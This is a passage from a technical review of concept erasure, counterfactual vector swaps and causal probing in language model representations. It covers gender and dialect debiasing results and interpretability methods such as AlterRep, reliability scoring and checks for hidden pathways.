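Matching the spread brought no benefit here, and both maps greatly reduced the gap. But they also lowered accuracy by 26 points, to 64.7%, at the strongest imbalance, which Singh and colleagues describe as a moderate effect. Some loss is unavoidable, because dialect alone predicts the sentiment 95% of the time at that imbalance, and a fair classifier can't rely on it. However, the classifier still reached 84.5% in the 50% row, where dialect was no help, so the fall to 64.7% suggests that the maps removed much of the sentiment information along with the dialect.

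A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose one coordinate of the vector records sentiment, with 1 for positive and −1 for negative. At the strongest imbalance, its mean is 0.9 for African-American English and −0.9 for Standard American English. Mean matching adds 1.8 to every Standard American English tweet, which moves the negative ones from −1 to 0.8. The positive tweets in African-American English stay at 1. These two groups make up 95% of the data, and the classifier can now barely distinguish them. A true counterfactual would have changed the dialect of the negative tweets and left their sentiment at −1.

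Since the training data has sentiment labels, one could fit the shift separately among positive and negative tweets and average the two. In this example, the shift in the sentiment coordinate would then be zero. Singh and colleagues don't report testing this.

Erasure has the same problem. Akbari and colleagues' erasure method, Obliviator, is meant to hide a concept from nonlinear classifiers too. It trains a network to make the vectors statistically independent of the concept while preserving their relation to the task labels and to the original vectors. It then rearranges the result to make the task information easier to use, and repeats both steps. On dialect data with an 80% imbalance, Obliviator reduced the TPR gap from 0.38 to 0.09, but sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. This loss of 14.6 points is almost the same as MiMiC's 14.7 in the table's 80% row. The experiments differ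 in other ways, so the close match may be a coincidence, but both losses probably have the same cause.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) offers a partial remedy. LEACE takes no account of the task, so this variant also requires the erasure to leave the covariance between the vectors and the task label unchanged. This is possible only if the vectors' covariances with the concept and with the task point in different directions, and those directions converge as the imbalance approaches 100%. Even when the method works, the proof by He and colleagues implies that the dialects must still differ within at least one sentiment.

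### Adding swapped vectors

If swapped vectors are added to the training data instead, the classifier can work on unedited vectors once it is in use. In 2026, Saillenfest trained neural networks on 50,000 original vectors and 50,000 swapped copies, using biographies encoded by BERT and tweets encoded by DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emojis. The table gives accuracy, the TPR gap and the summed difference in label rates.

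| Training vectors | Biographies | Dialect tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 78.3% / 0.171 / 0.568 | 75.8% / 0.155 / 0.268 |
| With mean-matching swaps | 73.9% / 0.136 / 0.534 | 75.5% / 0.154 / 0.265 |
| With MiMiC swaps | 73.3% / 0.099 / 0.449 | 75.5% / 0.144 / 0.243 |
| With MUtE swaps | 76.1% / 0.105 / 0.470 | 75.6% / 0.109 / 0.154 |

On the biographies, MiMiC and MUtE reduced the TPR gap about equally, but accuracy was nearly three points higher with MUtE. Saillenfest fitted MUtE on texts with gender labels, then applied it to a separate set with occupation labels. A version that had both labels for every text did about as well, with a gap of 0.099 at 75.6% accuracy, so the occupation data doesn't need gender labels.

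MiMiC lowered accuracy by five points here, compared with 1.4 when Singh and colleagues moved everyone's vectors, using BERT. The gap may be partly due to the different classifiers, but it may also depend on how the moved vectors are used. MiMiC can move a male doctor's vector towards those of female nurses. If it moves everyone's vectors, those of new male doctors land in the same place, and the classifier can learn to recognise them there. If the moved vector is only an extra training example, it trains the classifier to label a vector resembling a real nurse's as a doctor's.

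On the tweets, the linear swaps barely reduced the gap. Neural networks could still recognise the dialect 84.5% of the time after LEACE, so most of the information they use is not in the difference in means. A classifier of the same kind can probably distinguish a shifted tweet from a real one in the other dialect, and so can still classify the real one differently. MUtE, which changes the vectors nonlinearly, reduced the gap by 30% with almost no loss of accuracy.

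Saillenfest also tested erasure with MUtE, using a different training set and therefore a different baseline. On the biographies, the erasure reduced the gap by 45%, from 0.164 to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 80.0% to 70.2%. The added swaps reduced the gap by 39% from their own baseline, and accuracy fell by 2.2 points. The erasure reduced the demographic parity difference by 32%, compared with 17% for the swaps. KRaM, an older nonlinear erasure method, had a gap of only 0.056, but its accuracy was 51.2%.

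The advantage over erasure disappears with a linear classifier and a linear swap. Lemberger and Saillenfest added a swapped copy of every biography, using their regression-based swap, and compared the result with linear erasure. The average TPR gap, weighted by the size of each occupation, fell from 0.070 to 0.060 with added swaps and to 0.059 with erasure. Accuracy stayed at about 79% throughout. (Weighting makes these gaps smaller than the root mean squares above, because professors make up about 30% of the data and rare occupations hardly count.)

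Their results also show that testing a classifier with the same swap used to train it can exaggerate the improvement. Swapping a biography's gender changed the classifier's predicted probabilities by 0.088 on average before swaps were added to the training data, and by 0.003 afterwards. Without the added data, 38% of the male interior designers whom the classifier labelled correctly after a swap had been mislabelled as architects before it. With the added data, the equivalent figure for men was below 1% for every pair of occupations. But 86% of the gap between real men and women remained, and the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only from 0.81 to 0.69.

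### Adding swapped texts

Avitan and colleagues added decoded texts rather than vectors to the training data. They trained a linear classifier on top of RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, using several versions of the biographies.

| Training texts | Accuracy | TPR gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.4% | 14.27 |
| Unedited inversions only | 81.5% | 13.69 |
| Biographies without gender words | 85.3% | 11.22 |
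| Originals with LEACE texts | 86.6% | 12.95 |
| Originals with MiMiC texts | 86.1% | 12.13 |
| Originals with MiMiC+ texts | 85.8% | 10.59 |

Adding texts made with MiMiC+, the version that pushes vectors well past the target group, reduced bias more than deleting pronouns and similar gender words did. Adding texts made with LEACE or MiMiC reduced bias less than the deletion, which needs no inversion model. Avitan and colleagues' claim that the added texts reduced bias more than the deletion is therefore true only of MiMiC+. All three kinds of added text lowered accuracy less than the deletion did.

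The experiment also lacks a control that adds unedited inversions to the originals. Such texts would double the training data and replace unusual wording with more predictable wording, without changing anyone's gender. Training on the inversions alone lowered the gap by 0.58 points, though it also lowered accuracy by five points. Extra text seems to help on its own, because the F1 score, which also takes false alarms into account, rose with all three kinds of added text. We therefore can't tell how much of LEACE's 1.32-point improvement, or MiMiC's 2.14-point improvement, came from the edit.

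MiMiC+ may work best because it produced the most stereotyped texts. For example, it turned a doctor with an "MD" into a registered nurse, but the training label for that text is still "physician". From such examples, a classifier could learn that stereotypically female wording is compatible with being a physician, in addition to learning to ignore pronouns. If this explanation is right, a swap that makes a poor counterfactual can still be a useful training example. The explanation also predicts some loss of accuracy, and MiMiC+ did have the lowest accuracy of the three.

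Rewriting the texts directly avoids the errors of an inversion model, but the amount of rewriting depends on the language. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) describes swapping gender in the description, job title and work experience entries of job seekers' profiles. French, Spanish and German profiles needed extensive rewriting because job titles and adjectives change with gender, while English profiles often stayed almost the same. The rewriting rarely introduced errors, but the researchers still had to check by hand that only gender had changed.

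### What each procedure needs in use, and what it hides

The procedures also differ in what they require after training. The table compares them for gender.

| Procedure | Must edit each new vector | Must know or guess each person's gender | Gender in the vectors that the classifier reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase with LEACE | Yes | No | Hidden from linear classifiers only |
| Erase with MUtE | Yes | Yes | Mostly hidden |
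| Move everyone with MiMiC | Yes | Yes | Hidden from linear classifiers, and partly from others |
| Add swapped vectors or texts | No | No | Fully readable |

An employer who moved every applicant's representation to one gender would have to guess each applicant's gender before assessing the application. A man wrongly guessed to be a woman may get the treatment the edit was meant to prevent. LEACE avoids this problem by applying the same map to everyone.

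Added training examples only encourage the classifier to ignore gender, so anyone who trains a new classifier on the same vectors can recover the original bias. Erasure is meant to prevent this, but LEACE does little to prevent it when the new classifier is a neural network.

Saillenfest's fairness results show that some information about gender remains after MUtE's erasure, even though a neural network trained as a probe did no better than guessing. The differences in label rates between men and women still add up to 0.391. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women, someone who knew only the predicted occupations could therefore guess gender correctly about 60% of the time (a half plus a quarter of 0.391). The occupation classifier's only input was the erased vectors, so they must still contain this information. Anyone who uses a failed probe as evidence of erasure should also check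 demographic parity.

Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator, a newer erasure method, kept more task accuracy than older methods at every level of erasure, and that it lost less accuracy with more capable language models. The losses measured with BERT may therefore be larger than they would be with current encoders. In October 2026, Simai and colleagues reported an even better balance between accuracy and erasure on Bias in Bios. Their autoencoder, which uses no occupation labels, beat even the version of Obliviator that learns from them. A user could also train the autoencoder once and compare its erasure with its swap on the same task.

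None of these procedures addresses every source of unfairness. Saillenfest warns that a model that can no longer use one attribute may rely more on proxies for it, which could harm people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. For example, the TPR gap between men and women could be small even when the gap between black and white women is large.

### Which group should everyone join?

Moving every man's vector to female makes women's biographies the standard, and moving every woman's to male makes men's the standard. One objection is that this choice is a value judgement presented as a technical setting. Singh and colleagues say they chose the direction for convenience and intended no normative message, but acknowledge that such choices may reinforce harmful gender norms. They also warn that shifting vectors in one direction could accidentally strengthen existing biases.

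In their preliminary experiments, moving everyone to male or everyone to female gave similar results. This follows if the classifier is trained after the move, because MiMiC's female-to-male map is the exact inverse of its male-to-female map. If everyone has moved to male, applying the male-to-female map to all the vectors gives the dataset with everyone moved to female. An unpenalized logistic regression can offset this change by adjusting its weights and intercept, so it makes the same predictions for the same people either way. A penalty or a different classifier can lead to small differences.

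The direction matters much more if nobody retrains the classifier. Suppose that, for the classifier from the start of this section, a perfect swap gives each man the treatment he would have received as a woman. If we move everyone to female, the classifier recognises 90% of nurses and 80% of surgeons of both genders. If we move everyone to male, it recognises 60% of nurses and 90% of surgeons. Both choices remove the TPR gap, but the first makes male surgeons worse off and the second makes female nurses worse off.

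Adding swapped examples in both directions avoids having to choose a target group. So does LEACE, which moves both groups to a common mean.

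## Swapping or erasing to find out what a model uses

A probe can show that a model's vectors carry a concept, but not that the model uses it. *Causal probing* tests for use more directly. A researcher erases or swaps the concept in the vectors at one layer, runs the remaining layers on the edited vectors, and checks whether the output changes.

Most of these experiments concern grammar, where rules determine the right output. In "The boy with the keys (locks/lock) the door", the verb must be "locks" because its subject, "boy", is singular. The plural "keys" just before the verb is a distractor. BERT, which was trained to fill gaps in sentences, nearly always picks the right verb here. Causal probing can test whether it does so by using the subject's number (singular or plural).

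### Deleting a grammatical property or changing its value

*Amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, erases a concept from a model's representations to test whether the model uses it. The erasure method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes each vector's component along the classifier's weights, and repeats both steps on what is left. If the model's predictions then change, the concept presumably mattered to them.

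Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, turned this erasure into a swap called *AlterRep*. Let *h*<sup>N</sup> be the vector that INLP leaves behind, and let *w*₁ to *w*<sub>m</sub> be the directions it removed, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. AlterRep puts the removed components back with a sign that the user chooses:

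$$r(h) = h^{N} \pm \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|w_i^{\top}h\right|\, w_i$$

The plus and minus signs give the two concept values. Suppose a vector's components along two directions are 3 and −1. At a strength *α* of 1, the plus version has components 3 and 1, and the minus version has −3 and −1. At a strength of 0, both components are zero, which is the same as erasure. AlterRep reflects only the components on the wrong side of a boundary, so it needs no label for the text.

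Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep to study relative clauses. In "The skater the officers love (is/are) happy", the relative clause "the officers love" modifies the noun "skater". The missing verb is outside the clause and must agree with "skater". The concept they edited was whether a word is inside a relative clause. If BERT uses this information as English grammar requires, changing the verb's vector to "inside" should make the wrong verb, "are", more likely, and changing it to "outside" should make "is" more likely.

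To find the directions, they generated 4,800 sentences for each of five types of relative clause, along with similar sentences that had none. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies", but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". All the verbs were in the past tense, so the directions were unlikely to pick up the difference between singular and plural verbs. The edit used eight directions and a strength of 4.

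In test sentences whose two nouns differed in number, BERT-base originally gave the wrong verb 8% of the combined probability of "is" and "are". The "inside" edit raised this share by up to 14 percentage points, in layer 7 of 12. The "outside" edit lowered it by at most 2 points, in layer 6, and the error bars overlapped. Because the error was already low, leaving little room for improvement, Ravfogel and colleagues also looked at the sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong verb. On those sentences, the "outside" edit lowered the error by up to 16 points.

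Damaging the vector could change the output, which is the only prediction an erasure tests, but damage is unlikely to satisfy both of the opposite predictions that a swap tests. The rise in errors is clear evidence here, but the 16-point fall is weaker. In all of those sentences, the model initially gave the wrong verb more than half of the probability, so any disturbance that pushed the probabilities towards even would have lowered the error. Two controls make general damage a less likely explanation for the overall pattern. Edits along random directions caused only very small changes that did not fit the predictions, and the real edits had no significant effect when the nouns had the same number or the sentence had no relative clause.

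Probes could recognise relative clauses in every layer, but the edits had the predicted effects only in the middle layers (5 to 8). A successful probe at a layer is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the concept there. Ravfogel and colleagues also warn that an edit without an effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept, because AlterRep makes a linear edit and the layers above it are nonlinear.

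### Scoring the edit itself

These experiments are informative only if the edit changes the intended concept and leaves everything else alone. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well six methods do this in BERT, using Wikipedia sentences like the one about the boy and the keys. They fitted the edits on 40% of the sentences, trained separate *validation probes* on another 40%, and tested on the rest.

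One validation probe predicts the subject's number, and another predicts the distractor's. Canby and colleagues trained them only on unedited vectors, and chose the training sentences so that the two properties were independent. On the final layer's unedited vectors, the probes were right 99.4% and 88.4% of the time. The probes' predictions give three scores between 0 and 1:

- *Completeness* measures how fully the edit changed the subject's number. For a swap, it is one minus the total variation distance between the probe's prediction and certainty about the new value. For an erasure, the goal is an even prediction, and Canby and colleagues rescale the distance so that certainty about either value scores 0.
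- *Selectivity* measures how well the edit preserved the distractor's number. It is one minus the change in the probe's prediction, as a fraction of the largest change possible.
- *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its reliability is close to 0.

Suppose the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after an edit to a singular subject. If the edit was a swap, its completeness is 0.9. If it was an erasure, the probability is 0.4 away from 0.5, and rescaling doubles that distance to 0.8, so the completeness is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

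The table shows each method's scores in the final layer, at the strength that gave the highest reliability. The three nonlinear swaps train a neural network to recognise the concept, then change each coordinate slightly until the network predicts the new value. RLACE is a linear erasure that finds the directions to remove by training a projection and a classifier against each other.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
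|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear swap | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The comparison between AlterRep and INLP is the most informative, because both used the same classifiers. INLP preserved the distractor's number slightly better, but its completeness was a third of AlterRep's.

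The ranking was different in earlier layers. The nonlinear swaps were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. FGSM and PGD in layer 4 had the best results of any method in any layer. The erasures came last in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT stores the subject's number less linearly in early layers, which have many nonlinear steps after them, than in the final layer, where the output step needs it in linear form.

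### Why the erasures scored badly

Canby and colleagues argue that the problem is erasure itself, not INLP or RLACE. Changing the subject's number in "The boy with the keys" corresponds to replacing "boy" with "boys", but no sentence corresponds to deleting the number, because an English noun is either singular or plural. The validation probes were trained on vectors from real sentences, so a successful swap produces a vector like those in their training data, while an erasure may produce one unlike any of them.

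English has a near-exception in sentences like "The sheep by the gate (eats/eat) the grass", where nothing before the verb reveals whether there is one sheep or several. Canby and colleagues don't report running the validation probes on such sentences. Doing so would show whether the probes predict singular and plural equally when a real text leaves the number open.

The completeness score also makes an erasure's task harder. A swap scores well if it lands anywhere clearly on the new side of the probe's boundary, but an erasure has to land almost exactly on the boundary. Suppose each vector is a single number, −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and the validation probe gives a vector at *x* the plural probability

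$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10x}}$$

A swap that moves a singular subject from −1 to 0.5, three quarters of the way to plural at 1, has a completeness of 0.99. An erasure that lands at 0.2 instead of 0 scores 0.24. In the final layer, AlterRep worked best at a strength of 0.1. If both methods use the same directions, its edited vector differs from the erased one by a tenth of the deleted component, and that was enough for near-certain predictions of the new number. The probe's boundary must therefore be steep, which makes an even split between singular and plural hard to achieve.

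An erasure can even remove all the information and still have a completeness close to 0. About 70% of the subjects in the test data are singular, so the overall mean in the one-number example is −0.4, and LEACE would move every vector there. Nobody could recover the subject's number from identical vectors, but the probe would give "singular" a probability of 98%, and the completeness would be 0.04. Fitting LEACE to equal numbers of singular and plural subjects would move the vectors to 0 and raise the completeness to 1. Canby and colleagues didn't test LEACE, so we don't know how it would score on BERT.

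Canby and colleagues require even predictions because causal probing tests how the existing model responds to the edited vector, without retraining. If BERT treats −0.4 as singular, it doesn't treat the subject's number as unknown. Someone trying to hide a concept would instead need to check whether a new classifier could be trained to recover it. This difference is a good reason to use the score for causal probing, but a low score doesn't mean that the erasure left the information in place.

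Erasing a subject's number can show that BERT uses it even if accuracy falls only partway. If BERT treated every erased subject as singular, it would still choose the right verb for singular subjects but start choosing the wrong one for plural subjects. Accuracy would fall by only about 30 points, while a perfect swap would make nearly every verb wrong. Canby and colleagues found that AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to almost 0 at most strengths, and that more reliable methods generally had larger effects. Part of that pattern arises from comparing swaps with erasures, since even a perfect erasure would lower accuracy less than a perfect swap.

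These results all come from one model and one grammatical rule. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) applied the scores to two other models. On similar Wikipedia sentences, AlterRep had a reliability of 0.77 on Llama 3 8B but only 0.49 on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. Completeness was at least 0.95 on both, so the difference came from selectivity, which was 0.65 on Llama and 0.32 on Pythia. They didn't test any erasure methods, so their results don't show whether the gap between AlterRep and INLP holds in other models.

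Their own method, HDMI, had reliabilities of 0.87 and 0.89. It needs no classifier, because it moves the vector in whatever direction most increases the target verb's score relative to the original verb's. This is useful for controlling the output but a poor way to find out what a model uses. Because HDMI optimizes the edit to change the verb, the change isn't evidence that the model relies on the subject's number.

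### Which professions a classifier confuses

Swaps can also reveal which concept value a classifier favours in a particular decision. To find the pairs of confused professions mentioned earlier, Lemberger and Saillenfest looked for people in Bias in Bios whose profession the classifier recognised only after a gender swap. For male paralegals mistaken for attorneys, for example, they calculated

$$\frac{\text{male paralegals labelled "attorney" before the swap and "paralegal" after it}}{\text{male paralegals labelled "paralegal" after the swap}}$$

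Of the male paralegals whom the classifier recognised as paralegals when their vectors were female, 33% had been classified as attorneys when their vectors were male. Only male interior designers mistaken for architects had a higher share, at 38%. The share was 14% for male dietitians mistaken for professors. Among women, the highest share was 11%, for surgeons mistaken for physicians.

Some of these percentages are based on very few people. Of the male interior designers recognised after the swap, the classifier had previously labelled 38.46% as architects and 5.13% as photographers, which fits 15 and 2 people out of 39. The figures for dietitians fit 6 and 2 people out of 43.

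The measure also counts only the labels that the swap corrects. An edit that disturbed the vectors at random would correct some labels by chance, and the wrong label would often have been "professor", the most common profession. Four of the ten highest shares for men involve people mislabelled as professors, so these are less convincing than the confusions with architects and attorneys. Counting the men whom the classifier labelled correctly before the swap but incorrectly afterwards would show how much of the change is random.

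Erasing the concept would probably reveal many of the same confusions, because the classifier is linear. But LEACE moves the average vector only about half as far as the swap does, so fewer labels would flip.

### When correlated concepts change too

The decoded biographies showed that an edit can change other concepts along with the intended one. This possibility is a common objection to causal probing. Canby and colleagues credit the objection to Kumar and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that these unintended changes may cause most of an edit's effect.

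Canby and colleagues reply that the earlier evidence came from linear erasures and from settings that retrain a model on the edited vectors. Causal probing leaves the model unchanged and can use swaps instead of erasures. That limits what the earlier evidence shows, but their own scores suggest that swaps have the same problem. AlterRep's selectivity of 0.72 is slightly worse than INLP's 0.78, and the nonlinear swaps scored 0.40 or less in the final layer.

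These side effects probably come partly from the data. Canby and colleagues deliberately left the natural correlations in the sentences they used to fit the edits. In the test data, the distractor is plural about 14% of the time when the subject is singular and 29% of the time when the subject is plural. A classifier trained to recognise the subject's number can therefore use the distractor's number as a clue, and an edit based on that classifier may change both.

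Balancing the training sentences can remove a known correlation. Ravfogel and colleagues did this by using the same words inside and outside relative clauses. For other concepts, Sood suggests collecting minimal rewrites for each concept separately and comparing the directions in which the vectors move. For biographies, one set of rewrites could change only the gender and another only the profession. If the two sets of directions are nearly the same, or if a vector's position along the gender directions predicts the profession, an edit can't isolate gender in that encoder.

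### Vectors the model never produces

Edits can also push vectors outside the model's normal range (see the discussion of constant shifts). In causal probing, this can produce the expected output for the wrong reason.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed a small example in which mean matching does this. A vector has four coordinates and feeds three units:

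$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\ 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5)\\ u_2 &= \max(0,\ x_2 - 0.5)\\ u_3 &= \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4) \end{aligned}$$

The network assigns a text to class A if any unit is above zero, and to class B otherwise. Each class contains two texts. Mean matching turns B into A by adding (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Text | Vector | *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
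| First A text | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Second A text | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| First B text | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Second B text | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B text, moved | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B text, moved | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

Both moved texts get the intended class, but the first gets it only through *u*₃, which is inactive for every real text. Grant and colleagues call such a route a *hidden pathway* and consider an edit that activates one potentially *pernicious*. An edit that leaves the natural range only in directions the later layers ignore is usually *harmless*. Whether an edit is pernicious or harmless depends on the claim it is used to support. The route may not matter if the aim is just to change the output, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to discover how the model normally works.

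Grant and colleagues also moved the edited vectors back among the real A vectors. This correction moves both texts to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A vectors, which the network assigns to B. They took this as confirmation that the hidden pathway had caused the change, but it shows only that the network may treat an average of real vectors differently from a real vector. It can't show that the change in the second B text, which used the normal unit *u*₁, was wrong.

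In actual language models, Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of edit, including shifts along a mean difference, moved vectors away from their natural distribution. They recommend reporting the size of this departure and testing edits in several contexts, since a hidden pathway may change the output in only some contexts. As a partial remedy, they trained edits with a penalty for distance from the average of real vectors that have the intended concept values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the departure without making the edits less accurate. The penalty suits swaps better than erasures, because an erasure has no real vectors with the intended value to aim for.

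A simple check on an edit is to compare the edited vector with the original. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edits to Gemma 3 kept the cosine with the original vector above 0.99 and changed its length by at most 10%. However, the cosine between vectors from different texts at the same position was usually at least 0.997, and their lengths varied by about as much as the edits changed them, so replacing a vector with one from an unrelated text would usually pass the same check.

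In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from real vectors can identify hidden pathways. They planted pathways in four language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, that ordinary prompts in the test never activated. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that". After each edit, they switched the planted pathways off. If a successful edit then stopped working, it had relied on them.

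Each warning sign's score is how often it ranked an edit that succeeded by the wrong route as more suspicious than one that succeeded by the right route, so guessing would score 0.5. On the gender task, measures of distance from nearby real vectors scored only 0.21 to 0.46. Edits that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to real vectors than the others, so a small distance is not evidence that an edit used the right route.

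Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced each neuron in those layers back into the range it has in unedited runs with the same output, and measured how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When the pathway spread its effect over 128 neurons that each stayed within range, the score fell to 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing combinations of neurons helped in most of these cases but not on Qwen's gender task, where the score was 0.48.

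The risk was greatest for edits trained to produce a particular output. Liu and Chen tested *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which searches for directions whose values can be exchanged between two texts to produce the expected answer. When they trained it on models with pathways that visibly affected individual neurons, those pathways produced most of the effect in 81–100% of its successes on the gender task. Mean matching and MiMiC don't use the model's output for fitting, so they can't search for a hidden pathway this way, but they can still activate one by accident.

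These percentages describe models that have hidden pathways and don't measure how common such pathways are. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for subject-verb agreement when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the concept and applied it to the prompt's last token. The check can miss pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range, so the true share of edits that rely on hidden pathways could be higher.

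### Copying the value from a second text

A researcher can also keep an edit realistic by taking the new value from a real text. In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies all or part of a vector from one run into the other. To copy a single concept, the researcher first rewrites the vectors in coordinates that separate that concept from everything else.

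In the earlier two-group example, *a* = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ carried the concept and *b* = −*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ was the kept part. Both equal 5 for the text at (1, 2). If the source is a text at (3, 1), where *a* is 10, the intervention copies the 10, keeps *b* at 5, and produces (2.5, 2.5). If the source is at (4, 1), where *a* is 13, it produces (3.4, 2.8). The regression-based swap always gave (1.46, 2.15) for this text because it predicted *a* from the text's own kept part.

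Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, copied whole vectors to study how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. In one run, the examples had the labels "true" and "false", and in another they had "cat" for true and "dog" for false. The researchers suspected that the model first works out the answer and then translates it into the prompt's labels. To test this, they copied the last token's vector from a run that would output "true" into a run that would output "dog". If they were right, the second run should output "cat", which neither run would have produced alone.

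On Gemma-7B, copying a vector from an early layer usually left the output as "dog". Copying from layers 18 to 20 produced "cat" at least 70% of the time for nearly all the label sets Tao and colleagues tried. Copying from later layers increasingly produced "true", as if the translation had already taken place. They found similar patterns in other models, including one with 70 billion parameters.

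The model had really computed each copied vector, though the combination of that vector with the rest of the second run might never occur naturally. Copying only part of a vector is riskier. In an example from Grant and colleagues, the real vectors fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They proved that some combination will fall outside the natural range unless the real vectors fill a box aligned with the coordinates.

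To copy a single concept, methods for interchange interventions learn from pairs of inputs that differ only in that concept, while INLP and AlterRep need only labelled texts, as Canby and colleagues explain. The source text must also have the desired value. One can copy a plural subject into a singular sentence, but deleting grammatical number would require a source such as the sentence about the sheep. RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, evaluates interchange interventions by criteria much like completeness and selectivity, which are used to evaluate causal probing.
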